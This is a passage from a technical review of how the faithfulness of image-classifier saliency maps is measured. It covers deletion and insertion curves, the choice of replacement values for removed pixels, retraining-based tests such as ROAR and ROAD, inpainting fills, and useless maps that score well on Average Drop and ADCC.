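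They rescale each score so that the worst possible order for that model and input gets 0 and the best gets 1. Finding these limits exactly means trying every order, which is feasible only for short inputs. For longer ones, they use a search that keeps only the most promising partial orders. Rescaling the seal reader's scores makes the disagreement between the two measures clear. The order A, M, B gets 0.06 for deletion and 0.94 for insertion.

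Unscaled comparisons can mislead even within one paper. Petsiuk and colleagues report better insertion scores for ResNet50 than for the older VGG16, but all four methods had better deletion scores on VGG16. They nevertheless write that the scores are better for ResNet50, which they find natural because it is the better classifier.

Samek and colleagues found that AOPC tracked accuracy while a network was learning to classify CIFAR-10 pictures, and suggested that AOPC might help to judge networks without labelled data. They attributed the link to better-trained networks producing more meaningful maps. But AOPC can also rise without the maps becoming more faithful, because the highest AOPC a network can achieve can change during training. For example, if the network becomes more confident, its score has further to fall.

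### What the curves leave out

All versions of these measures use the saliency values only to rank the regions. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, call such measures "value-agnostic". A map with values of 0.9 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.2 for M gets the same scores as one with 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, although a viewer would conclude from the second map that the mark matters about as much as the seals.

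The order also doesn't determine where the relevant part ends. The order A, B, M has an AOPC of 0.4375 whether the explanation presents A, A with B, or all three as the selected region. The full curve provides a hint, because the score drops sharply after the second removal, but averaging discards it. We therefore can't use AOPC to decide whether A alone or A with B is the better region to show someone.

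The curves also test very few of the possible combinations of visible and hidden regions. With three regions, there are eight combinations, and a removal curve includes four. With 100 regions, there are about $10^{30}$, and the curve includes 101. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) traces the flaws of these tests to the assumption that features can be treated separately.

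This makes the individual steps of a curve easy to misread. The seal reader treats seals A and B as interchangeable, but in the order A, B, M, removal makes seal B look sixteen times as important as A, and restoration does the reverse.

Interactions can also make a map with correct values score badly. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows this with a constructed score that depends on four features and equals 1 when all four are present. Removing only feature 1 lowers the score by 0.60, and removing only feature 2, 3 or 4 lowers it by 0.15, 0.10 or 0.05 respectively. A map with exactly these values would rank features 1 and 2 highest. Shanklin and colleagues then test three maps by keeping or removing each map's top two features, which amounts to checking one point on each curve.

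| Top two features | Score with only these two (higher is better) | Score without these two (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

The map with the correct single-feature effects scores worst on both tests, and each of the other two maps scores best on one. The score is not especially odd, since restoring a feature never lowers it. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that one test checks whether the prediction depends on the selected features, while the other checks whether those features are enough to support it. A saliency map alone doesn't show which of these two claims is intended.

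### When deletion and insertion favour different methods

Real comparisons have produced the same kind of conflict. In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) compared four methods on networks that assign a class to every pixel. In each picture, they removed or restored the top-ranked 20% of pixels within one class of object and measured the network's average confidence in that class over the same area.

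On both data sets, a method that hides one square of the image at a time and records the fall in confidence did best on deletion and worst on insertion. An adaptation of Grad-CAM did best on insertion. On one data set, restoring its top-ranked pixels raised confidence by 0.281, compared with 0.097 for the square-hiding method, although results varied widely between runs. Sakib and colleagues suggest that insertion favours broader maps, and they advise against ranking methods by insertion alone.

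The same caution applies to deletion. The square-hiding method builds its map by hiding parts of the picture and measuring the fall in the same quantity that the deletion test uses, so its success on that test is partly due to how the map is made.

Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, found a smaller conflict when they removed 196 patches one by one from pictures shown to a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches. On ImageNet, an existing method, AGCAM, had the better area when the most important patches were removed first (0.1607 against 0.1654 for their own method, BiCAM, where lower is better). BiCAM had the better area when the least important were removed first (0.5478 against 0.5298, where higher is better). BiCAM wins on the difference between the two areas because its lead in the second test is larger than its deficit in the first.

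Some published conflicts between deletion and insertion rankings are harder to interpret because the classifiers differ too. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) compares nine entries on bird pictures, and the B-cos vision transformer ranks second on deletion and last on insertion. This network is designed to produce its own explanations, and several of the other entries also use their own networks. The result may therefore reflect how these networks respond to missing pixels more than the quality of their explanations.

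### Methods trained on the curves

If deletion and insertion scores define a good explanation, it seems more direct to search for the order that scores best than to invent a method on other grounds and then test it on those scores. Zhou and Shah suggest such a search. They tried it on a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, removing or restoring words instead of pixels. Their search produced an average fall of 0.740 on removal, compared with 0.682 for LIME, the best existing method they tested. The search also did best on restoration.

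The obvious objection is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being good once people optimise for it. Zhou and Shah checked whether their explanations did badly on other measures or exploited quirks of the network, and found little sign of either. This is encouraging, but several of the other measures are also based on how predictions change when words are removed, and a sentence of about 19 words can be exploited in far fewer ways than an image with 50,000 pixels.

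In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to images by training a second network, AHA, to produce saliency maps with low deletion and high insertion scores for a given classifier. Sorting regions by saliency doesn't provide the gradients that ordinary training needs, because a tiny change in a saliency value either leaves the order unchanged or swaps two regions. They therefore used a soft version of sorting, in which each region can partly occupy several ranks and is partly removed at each step. AHA produces a map for a new picture in one pass, and a few extra training steps on that picture can refine it.

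The two measures disagree again in the results for one vision transformer on 50,000 ImageNet pictures, averaged over three replacement values. TIS, which removes sets of patches and records the effect, was not trained on the curves. MDA searches for the best order separately for each picture.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Average drop (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
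| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 11.2% |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 48.7% |
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 15.9% |
| AHA with three refinement steps | 0.122 | 0.649 | 12.5% |

AHA beats TIS on deletion but loses on insertion, even though its training weighted both equally. Refinement puts it ahead on both, as expected, since each step adjusts the map to improve these two scores on the image being tested. Good scores on these curves are therefore evidence that the training worked, but no longer independent evidence that the maps are faithful.

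The last column shows why other tests are needed. It gives the average drop in classifier score when each picture is multiplied by its saliency map, scaled from 0 to 1. This test depends on the saliency values as well as their order. MDA has the same insertion score as unrefined AHA, but its average drop is three times as large. One likely reason is that its maps rank the regions well but give low values to much of the evidence. Schinagl and colleagues also report that AHA does well on other removal tests and at matching object outlines, and they acknowledge that deletion and insertion are proxy measures.

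Guo and colleagues prove that a single map can be optimal on ten faithfulness measures at once, including deletion and insertion, if summing its values over any set of regions correctly ranks the sets by the effect of removing them. Such a map exists for the seal reader, with equal values for the two seals and zero for the mark. No such map exists for the four-feature example from Shanklin and colleagues, because the single removals require features 1 and 2 to have higher values than 3 and 4, but removing 3 and 4 together does more damage than removing 1 and 2 together. The theorem's condition therefore excludes the interactions that cause the measures to conflict.

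Training on the curves can also produce maps that exploit weaknesses of the particular classifier. Schinagl and colleagues warn that ranking single pixels would allow AHA to produce fine patterns of this kind, so they rank larger squares during training, vary the size and position of the squares at random, and penalise isolated peaks in the map. The curves alone don't rule out such patterns, because a scatter of pixels that happened to confuse the network would also give a steep deletion curve. The safeguards therefore add an assumption about what an explanation should look like.

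## What replaces the removed pixels

Most image classifiers need a value for every pixel, so anyone who removes a region has to put something in its place. This *replacement value*, or fill, may be black, grey, random noise, a blurred copy of the original or newly generated content. The choice of fill affects deletion and insertion curves, as well as the tests for sufficient and destroying regions. When the classifier's score falls after a removal, the cause may be the lost evidence or the fill itself.

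### Why no fill is neutral

Dabkowski and Gal point out that every way of removing evidence also introduces some. A green patch can suggest grass, which may raise the probability of "giraffe" or any other class that often appears with grass. A sharp boundary around the patch also creates shapes that weren't in the photograph. At worst, these edges form an adversarial pattern that people barely notice but that changes the classifier's answer, like the mask on Dabkowski and Gal's tabby cat.

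Blurring avoids sharp edges but may leave the evidence in place. Seashores and mountains, for example, consist mostly of large, smooth shapes that stay recognisable after blurring. Dabkowski and Gal therefore chose the fill at random while training their masking network, using a heavily blurred copy of the picture half the time and a random colour with added noise otherwise. This made it harder for the network to exploit the quirks of one fill, but neither fill is neutral on its own.

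A partly filled picture is also usually an *out-of-distribution image*, one unlike those the classifier was trained on. Few training photographs are half black, so training did not determine how the classifier should respond to one. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out random squares of ImageNet pictures and recorded what a ResNet-50 predicted. When half of each picture was missing, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle", which a grid of black squares somewhat resembles. Jain and colleagues call this effect *missingness bias*.

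The bias can make a removal test useless. Jain and colleagues compared four LIME explanations for the ResNet-50's predictions: one computed from the network itself, one from a separately trained copy, one from a different type of network, and a random one. Blacking out the top-ranked regions changed the predictions at roughly the same rate for all four. The fill colour also affected the explanations themselves. When LIME used eight different colours on the same network, the top-ranked regions agreed little more than random choices would.

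Missingness bias can also favour a particular class. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly labels "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant patches changes the label to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. A saliency map that wrongly ranked those patches as most important would get a good deletion score on this scan.

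### One linear classifier, two best explanations

Unfamiliar images are only part of the problem. The fill can change the best explanation even for a classifier that behaves the same way on every input. Take a linear classifier with two features and weights of 1 and 3, so that its score is $x_1+3x_2$. For the input (4, 1) the score is 7. Replacing the value $x_i$ with $b_i$ lowers the score by

$$w_i(x_i-b_i)$$

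where $w_i$ is the feature's weight.

| Fill | Fall from removing feature one | Fall from removing feature two | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 4 | 3 | Feature one |
| (3, 0) | 1 | 3 | Feature two |

With zeros as the fill, the best deletion order removes feature one first, and the scores are 7, 3 and 0. With (3, 0) as the fill, the best order removes feature two first, and the scores are 7, 4 and 3. The ranking changes even though the classifier and the input are the same and we know the classifier's formula exactly. This happens because a feature's importance is a difference between two inputs, and the fill provides the second one.

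The formula also implies that removing a feature changes nothing if the feature already has the same value as the fill, whatever its weight. With a black fill, a linear classifier's black pixels can therefore never count as important. A similar problem occurs with real networks. Lindl and colleagues tried eight simple fill colours on a photograph of a plaster that the network classified as "band-aid", and LIME did not rank the plaster as the most important region with any of them. They explain that LIME works poorly when the fill resembles the original colour, or when the outline of the filled area reveals what was there.

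In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard and colleagues derive the best deletion order for any linear classifier. When removed features are set to zero, the best order ranks them by weight times value. Gradients multiplied by the input, Integrated Gradients with a zero reference, RISE, and hiding one feature at a time all produce this ranking for a linear classifier. Plain gradients rank by weight alone, so they can do worse on this test even when computed correctly.

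Picard and colleagues also consider noise, adding a random number between 0 and 1 to each removed feature. Removing the smallest weight first then gives the best expected deletion score. They conclude the reverse, that plain gradients score best because gradients rank the largest weights first. The noise averages ½, so adding it to a feature with weight $w$ raises the expected score by $w/2$, and lower scores are better on deletion. In the example above, removing feature two first gives expected scores of 7, 8.5 and 9, while removing feature one first gives 7, 7.5 and 9.

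Even with this correction, their broader point holds: the two fills can still favour different methods, because the best order depends only on the weights with added noise but also on the input with zeros. However, their experiments replace the pixels with noise instead of adding noise to them, so the result for added noise doesn't apply. For a linear classifier, replacing a value with this noise has the same average effect as filling it with ½, so the best order depends on the input again.

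### Rankings on real networks

Using a ResNet50 and over 2,000 ImageNet pictures, Picard and colleagues found that deletion rankings change with the fill. They compared eleven fills, including black, the average colour of the data set, two kinds of noise, shuffled pixels, and pictures with scrambled frequencies. The rankings changed so much, they point out, that an evaluator could choose a fill to favour a particular method.

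In a test with 14,000 explanations, insertion rankings were much steadier. Picard and colleagues argue that this stability is a misleading reason to prefer insertion. They measured how unusual each partly filled picture was by comparing the network's internal features for it with those for the most similar training picture. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from pictures that were out of distribution. Most of the deletion score came from the early steps, when the picture was still largely intact.

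Their explanation for the stable insertion rankings is that insertion starts from a picture made entirely of fill. The best-scoring maps are those that bring the network back to familiar input in the fewest steps, and these may be the same maps whatever the fill. If so, agreement between fills reflects how the network handles strange pictures more than which map is faithful. On a vision transformer, insertion rankings varied more than on the ResNet50, and deletion rankings were just as unreliable. An earlier study had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score as a more consistent measure, but the result still depended on the fill.

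Picard and colleagues want a fill to remove evidence without making the picture too unusual. They measured removal by how far the network's raw class scores fell. Among the existing fills, those that removed more evidence also made the pictures more unusual. Many fills also weren't neutral, since the ResNet50 confidently assigned a class to most pictures that consisted only of fill.

They therefore designed a fill for each network. They started with the average strength of each spatial frequency in the data set, then searched for positions of the corresponding waves that brought the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible. If those outputs are all zero, the class scores come only from the constants in the last layer. The resulting images looked very different across nine networks, which supports the claim that no universal empty image exists.

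This fill balanced removing evidence and staying close to the training data better than the fixed fills did. Its success at removal is partly by design, since the search minimises the activity that produces the class scores. However, the search may not find the best image, and two networks tested with their own fills are no longer compared against the same image.

### Retraining after removal

Another remedy is to make the filled pictures familiar by training on them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, call their version ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It works as follows:

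1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test picture.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels in each picture with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures. A larger fall in accuracy counts in favour of the saliency method.

They repeat this for shares from 10% to 90%, training five networks each time to average out chance differences.

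Their results with randomly chosen pixels show how much the fill alone can lower accuracy. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced, but new networks trained on such pictures reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still contained enough information to classify most pictures, so most of the fall without retraining came from the unfamiliar input.

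Retraining also changed the results for several popular methods. Gradients, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation, which traces only positive signals back through the network, did no better than a random ranking. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better. One squares the noisy gradient maps before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, uses their variance.

Retraining takes a lot of computation. The full study needed 2,700 trained networks, five for each of 540 altered data sets. A more basic problem is that the retrained network is not the one the maps explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too.

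The argument is weaker when accuracy doesn't fall. Suppose every seal photograph in a data set contains both seals and the photographer's mark, and the original classifier relies only on the mark. A correct map ranks the mark first. Once the mark is removed from every picture, a new network can learn to recognise the seals instead, so its accuracy barely changes and the correct map scores poorly on ROAR. Hooker and colleagues suggest removing more and more pixels and looking for a sudden drop once all the redundant evidence is gone. But that drop would depend on where the map ranks the seals, which the original classifier never used.

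A fall in accuracy isn't conclusive either. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) describes data with two features, where the label always equals the first. One explanation method marks whichever feature is important to the model, while another always marks the first feature. The second method's maps contain no information about the model, yet they get the better ROAR score because removing the first feature always destroys the information about the label.

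The same problem appears with photographs. Song and colleagues removed half of each picture in a collection of 200 bird species and trained new networks. Accuracy was 71% when they removed scattered random pixels and 28% when they removed a single random rectangle of the same area. Neither method used the classifier to choose what to remove, but a rectangle can cover a whole bird, while removing scattered pixels leaves neighbouring pixels that show much the same thing.

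ROAR therefore gives better scores to blurry maps, whose top-ranked pixels form solid patches. Song and colleagues smoothed existing maps in two simple ways, without using the network or the picture. The smoothing can't have added any information about the network, but it improved the ROAR result in 150 of 162 comparisons. This bias may also partly explain why two methods won in the original study. Hooker and colleagues noticed that those methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread across the picture.

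### Filling from neighbouring pixels

A retrained network can also learn from the positions of the removed pixels. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which a network must classify whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map marks the object. When the object is removed, the hole still shows which side it was on, so accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

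To measure how much information removal masks leak in practice, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone. Each mask was a black-and-white picture showing only which pixels of a CIFAR-10 image a saliency method had selected. For one method the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images. A uniform fill exposes the mask because a network can easily detect which pixels have the fill colour.

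ROAD ("remove and debias") hides the mask by filling it with values that blend into the surroundings. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving each of the four direct neighbours a weight of 1/6 and each of the four diagonal ones 1/12. If some neighbours were removed too, their values are also unknowns, and ROAD solves all the equations together. It then adds a little random noise to make the averaging harder to detect.

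This fill made the results much more consistent. Rong and colleagues ranked eight saliency methods twice, once by removing the most relevant pixels first and once by removing the least relevant first. With retraining, the correlation between the two rankings rose from −0.01 with a uniform fill to 0.61 with the blended fill. Retraining also affected the rankings much less. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, the correlation between rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which cut the time needed to evaluate one method from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

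Consistent rankings aren't necessarily correct, and checking them requires networks whose evidence is known in advance. Like ROAR, ROAD also tends to give blurry maps better scores. Smoothing improved the ROAD result in 154 of Song and colleagues' 162 comparisons. ROAD is also designed to fill in removed pixels based on their surroundings, so it would replace a small dark mark on the water with water, but it would turn a large seal into a smooth smear, which is less likely to pass for part of a photograph.

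### Generated content

An inpainting program, trained on many photographs to complete missing areas, can produce a more realistic fill. It might replace a seal with waves and foam instead of a smear. Lindl and colleagues measured realism with the *Fréchet inception distance*, which compares a network's internal features for real and altered pictures. Lower values mean the two sets are more alike. They used 10,000 ImageNet pictures and five altered versions of each.

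| Fill for the hidden regions | Distance from real pictures |
|---|---|
| LaMa, a newer inpainting program | 6.727 |
| Average colour of each region | 30.532 |
| DeepFill, an older inpainting program | 56.524 |

Generated content is not always more realistic than a simple fill. LaMa's pictures were by far the closest to real ones, but DeepFill's were further from real ones than pictures with flat patches of colour. Generating content is also slower, at about 12 seconds per explanation with LaMa compared with 4.4 seconds for standard LIME.

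A realistic fill can restore the object that was supposed to be removed. In one of Lindl and colleagues' pictures, the area to be removed contained three rose hips, but thin traces of the fruit remained just outside its border. LaMa used these traces to paint the rose hips back in. When Lindl and colleagues widened the area by a few pixels, LaMa painted background instead. A removal test with the narrow mask would have indicated that the rose hips hardly mattered, because the fill had put them back.

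A wider mask doesn't help when the classifier relies on the surroundings. Picard and colleagues discuss a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the map correctly marks the snow, an inpainting program paints new snow to match the dog and the rest of the snowy scene. If the map marks the dog, the program paints snow there too, which adds to the evidence for "husky". They also show an example in which a diffusion-based inpainting program filled two quite different masks, one random and one more structured, with much the same content. The two explanations would get similar deletion scores although they mark different pixels.

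The result may also depend on which inpainting program is used. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) compared how people and vision-language models describe scenes after an object has been removed. It repeated the experiment with a second program of a different type, and the gap between people and models remained. Such a check can rule out quirks of a single program, but two programs trained on ordinary photographs would probably both paint snow behind a husky.

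### Leaving patches out

With a vision transformer, an evaluator can leave out patches of a picture instead of filling them in. The network turns each patch into a *token*, a list of numbers that also records the patch's position, and it can process fewer tokens than usual. This doesn't work for convolutional networks such as ResNet-50, because they slide small filters across a complete grid of pixels.

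When Jain and colleagues left tokens out, the transformer's predictions stayed spread across the classes instead of shifting towards mazes and crosswords. The transformer often kept its original prediction with large parts of the picture missing, and when the prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one. Its LIME explanation also did clearly better than a random one in the removal test. Training on pictures with missing patches made the ResNet-50 behave more like this, but made little difference to the transformer.

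The advantage comes from leaving the patches out, not from the transformer alone. In Sridhar and colleagues' example, the network that mistook a tumour scan for a healthy one was also a vision transformer, but its missing patches were black. Even when patches are left out, the remaining tokens still record their positions, so the network has access to the shape of the gap, which could reveal the class.

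For classifiers that outsiders can't modify, Sridhar and colleagues propose correcting the output. Their method, MCal, takes the raw class scores $z$ for a masked picture and computes $Wz+b$, with $W$ and $b$ chosen so that the corrected prediction matches the prediction for the intact picture as often as possible. This takes little compute and needs no access to the network's internals, and on brain scans it improved LIME explanations on a test of whether the top-ranked regions suffice. However, the correction is designed to recover the original class even when the mask covers the tumour. The explanation also describes the corrected classifier, which may differ from the one doctors use.

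### Four fills for breast scans

Poolpol and colleagues compared several fills on one medical task. They used 1,022 MRI samples, each showing one breast, and kept 116 for testing. Their classifier was a vision transformer that processes a scan as a series of slices. They ran the deletion test by removing 5% of the scan at each step.

The four replacement strategies were:

- black, at ten standard deviations below the average brightness
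- white, at ten standard deviations above it
- the lowest brightness found in the scan itself
- attention masking, which stops the transformer from using the selected patches at all.

The black and white values lay outside the range of every test scan. The table shows deletion scores, where lower is better, for a random ranking and three of the methods. Gradient Attention Rollout combines the transformer's attention weights with gradients across its layers, and HiResCAM is a more detailed variant of Grad-CAM.

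| Ranking | Black | White | Lowest brightness | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

The method with the better score changes from column to column, but the gaps between Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM are small and their 95% confidence intervals overlap under every fill. The data therefore don't show that changing the fill reverses their ranking.

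The comparison with the random ranking is more informative. With the black fill, even the best method beat the random ranking by only 0.009, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the two best methods beat it by 0.176. The maps were the same in both tests, so the black fill must have hidden differences between them. Black patches apparently reduced the network's confidence wherever they were. Filling with the lowest brightness in the scan, which is also dark but is a value the network has seen, separated the methods much better.

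Poolpol and colleagues consider attention masking the most principled option and used it for their other tests. The study covers only one task and one network, which classified 57% of the test samples correctly. This low accuracy doesn't invalidate the comparison, since a map can faithfully explain a wrong answer, but the best methods might differ for a more accurate network.

### Choosing an alternative

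An explanation of a classifier's decision compares the input with an alternative, and the fill determines that alternative. In the linear example, one ranking explains why the score for (4, 1) differs from the score for (0, 0), and the other explains why it differs from the score for (3, 0). Both are correct, so choosing between them requires someone to decide which comparison they want, which the classifier's formula can't determine.

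A black rectangle ten standard deviations darker than average never occurs in a breast scan, so few doctors would want to know how the classifier responds to it. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) includes a more meaningful option for medical images, which replaces each pixel with its average value in healthy training images. The test then shows whether the classifier would still report a disease if that area looked normal. An inpainting program can make the same comparison more realistic. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) cites medical research that replaces lesions with generated healthy tissue.

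In the seal photograph, replacing both seals with water tests whether the classifier would still label an empty sea "seal". Replacing them with otters tests what distinguishes a seal from an otter, and the best map might then mark the faces but not the wet fur that both animals have. Leaving the patches out tests what the rest of the picture supports by itself. Retraining tests what a new network could learn from the remaining pixels, which is useful for understanding a data set but doesn't explain a decision the old network already made.

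In the husky example, replacing snow with other snow correctly shows that the classifier doesn't depend on that particular patch of snow. To find out whether it depends on snow at all, the evaluator has to put something else behind the dog. Grass would work, although it might make the classifier slightly more likely to predict a giraffe.

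## Testing the measures themselves

Researchers can't compare a proxy measure with the true quality of explanations, but they can show that a measure is faulty. They can apply it to maps that explain nothing and to images where they know which pixels matter, check whether its results are consistent, and look for masks that encode the class.

### Maps that explain nothing

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, introduced *Average Drop*, the fall in the classifier score when the evaluator multiplies the picture by its saliency map. If $y$ is the score for the full picture and $o$ the score for the masked one, the drop is

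$$\mathrm{AD}=\frac{\max(0,\,y-o)}{y}$$

A fall from 0.8 to 0.4 is therefore a 50% drop, and a rise counts as zero. Lower averages are better. Domeniconi and colleagues print the formula with $o$ in the denominator, which would make the same fall a 100% drop and a fall from 0.8 to 0.2 a 300% drop. This is probably a mistake, because they then subtract the drop from 1 and need a result between 0 and 1.

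Average Drop does not penalize a map for marking too much. For the seal reader, a map of both seals has a drop of zero, but so does a map of the entire photograph. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a map called Fake-CAM, which is 1 everywhere except for a single 0 in the top left corner. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, with the VGG-16 network, its Average Drop was 0.15%, compared with 26% for Score-CAM, the best real method, and 66% for Grad-CAM. Fake-CAM also beat Grad-CAM on insertion with this network (35.7 against 19.6 on a scale to 100), but it came last on insertion with the other five networks tested and last on deletion with all six.

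Poppi and colleagues therefore combined Average Drop with two other quantities:

- *Coherency* is the correlation, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, between the map and a second map computed from the masked picture.
- *Complexity* is the average value of the map, so a map that marks less has a lower complexity.

Their combined score, ADCC, is a harmonic mean:

$$\mathrm{ADCC}=3\left(\frac{1}{\text{Coherency}}+\frac{1}{1-\text{Complexity}}+\frac{1}{1-\mathrm{AD}}\right)^{-1}$$

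ADCC is a harmonic mean, so one term near zero pulls the score close to zero. One of its terms is 1 minus complexity. Fake-CAM's complexity is almost 1, so its ADCC is 0.01 out of 100.

Domeniconi and colleagues got around this with a map that is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and another at 1. They rescale all maps to run from 0 to 1 before scoring, and the two odd pixels keep the others at 0.5. Multiplying a picture by this map halves its brightness, which often does little harm to recognition. The map's complexity is 0.5, and its coherency is 1 because it is the same for every picture. If the classifier loses no confidence on the darker picture, ADCC is 3/(1 + 2 + 1) = 0.75. Poppi and colleagues' average for Grad-CAM maps on ResNet-50 was 0.753. A constant map of 0.3 would score 0.875 if the classifier lost no confidence, which is above the best average of any real method in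 their study.

In practice, too, the half-bright map did about as well as real ones on both Average Drop and ADCC. Domeniconi and colleagues tested it on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with four networks, along with a map of random values and a map like Fake-CAM. All three scored low on ROAD. The version they used removes 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels and fills the gaps from the surroundings, once starting with the least relevant pixels and once with the most relevant. The ROAD score is the average difference between the classifier scores for the two orders. When nearly all the pixels have the same value, their order is arbitrary and the difference is close to zero.

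Domeniconi and colleagues' own measure, ARCC, is ADCC with ROAD in place of $1-\mathrm{AD}$. It also rejected the three useless maps, and unlike ROAD, it depends on the values in a map as well as their order. To show this, they raised every value in a Grad-CAM++ map to the power of 1/8, which makes faint areas bright but doesn't change the ranking. The ROAD score stayed at 0.71, while ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

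The ARCC formula needs a rule for maps that rank the pixels backwards, since these have a negative ROAD score. A coherency of 1, a complexity of 0.5 and a ROAD score of −0.5 give an ARCC of 3, but the maximum should be 1.

The three useless maps are also easy to detect because none of them contains information about where objects usually are. The central blob that beat real methods on the concentration score, which Domeniconi and colleagues did not try, would be a harder test. It is the same for every picture, so its coherency is perfect. It can also be small. Removing the centre of a photograph usually does more damage than removing the edges, so the blob would probably get a positive ROAD score.

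### Pictures where the evidence is known

Testing whether a measure scores better maps higher, and doesn't merely reject absurd ones, requires pictures in which the correct region is known. Domeniconi and colleagues made some by pasting circles, squares and triangles, each either filled or empty, onto crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. They varied the colour, size, angle and position of the shapes at random. All six classes had the same mix of backgrounds, and the test backgrounds were new to the networks. The networks still classified about 99% of the test pictures correctly, so they must have relied on the shapes.

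Domeniconi and colleagues then made maps with ten saliency methods on four networks and compared each map $L$ with the true shape $G$ by *cosine similarity*:

$$\mathrm{sim}(L,G)=\frac{L\cdot G}{\|L\|\,\|G\|}$$

The similarity between a map and the answer is 1 if the map is a scaled copy of the answer and 0 if the two don't overlap. A good measure should give high scores to the maps with high similarity. ARCC had the highest correlation with similarity, and Average Drop had the lowest.

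They repeated the comparison on FunnyBirds, a collection of artificial birds from which an evaluator can remove individual body parts. Its own score for maps is the average of three components: whether the map captures the parts the network needs, whether its values match the change in output when each part is removed, and whether it picks out the right parts when the class in question changes. ARCC and ROAD did about equally well, and Average Drop again came last.

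Average Drop's poor performance on both collections is the most convincing of these results because it agrees with what Fake-CAM had already shown. The success of ROAD and ARCC is less clear. The FunnyBirds score, like ROAD, depends partly on removing parts of the image and measuring how the output changes, so some agreement between them is expected. ARCC gives higher scores to small maps, and Domeniconi and colleagues deliberately included very small shapes, for which the correct map is small. This may partly explain why ARCC led on the shapes but only tied with ROAD on the birds.

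The answer key also records where the evidence is, which may be more than the network uses. One corner might be enough to recognise a triangle. If a network relied on half of a shape, a map that marked exactly that half would have a similarity of only 0.71 to the answer key. A network probably also needs the pixels inside the outline, where the background shows through, to tell an empty circle from a filled one.

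These pictures leave out some difficulties of natural photographs. Each picture has a single shape, so the test has no equivalent of the choice between seal A and both seals, on which deletion and insertion disagree. In a photograph, the background may also be part of the evidence. The class activation maps in this test came from an early stage of each network, where they are sharper but noisier than the maps most people use. A measure that sorts those maps well might do worse on maps that are all fairly good. Domeniconi and colleagues want to add more varied objects, more complex backgrounds and partly hidden objects.

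Yang and Kim (2019) made test images that are closer to real photographs by pasting photographed objects into photographed scenes. They trained networks to name either the object or the scene, so the correct saliency map for the same image depends on the network's task. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) describe this work in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*.

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, instead used mosaics of four ordinary photographs, two from the target class and two from other classes. Their basic measure, *precision*, is the share of positive saliency that falls on the two correct photographs, so a map that ignores the class would get about 0.5. They designed an easy set of mosaics (tabby cats and sports cars) and a hard set (two similar breeds of mountain dog). As they expected, precision was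 clearly higher on the easy set.

As with agreement scores, though, low precision can be due to either the map or the network. Fresz and colleagues also point out that a method could get a perfect score by marking a single pixel. A map that marked only one of the two correct photographs would score as well as one that marked both.

### Whether a measure gives consistent results

Psychologists have the same problem when they design a personality test, because they can't observe a personality directly. They distinguish *validity*, whether a test measures what it should, from *reliability*, whether its results are consistent. A test must be reliable to be valid, but reliability isn't enough. For example, the file size of a heatmap might rank saliency methods the same way on every picture, even though computing it doesn't involve the classifier.

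Tomsett and colleagues applied these ideas to saliency measures in 2020. Gevaert and colleagues report that Tomsett's team found the scores depended heavily on details such as whether the evaluator replaces pixels with zeros or noise, and whether the evaluator removes the most or the least important pixels first. Measures that were all intended to capture accuracy didn't seem to capture the same property.

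Fresz and colleagues applied two of these reliability tests to their mosaics. In one, each picture acts as a judge that ranks the saliency methods, and *Krippendorff's alpha* shows how well the judges agree:

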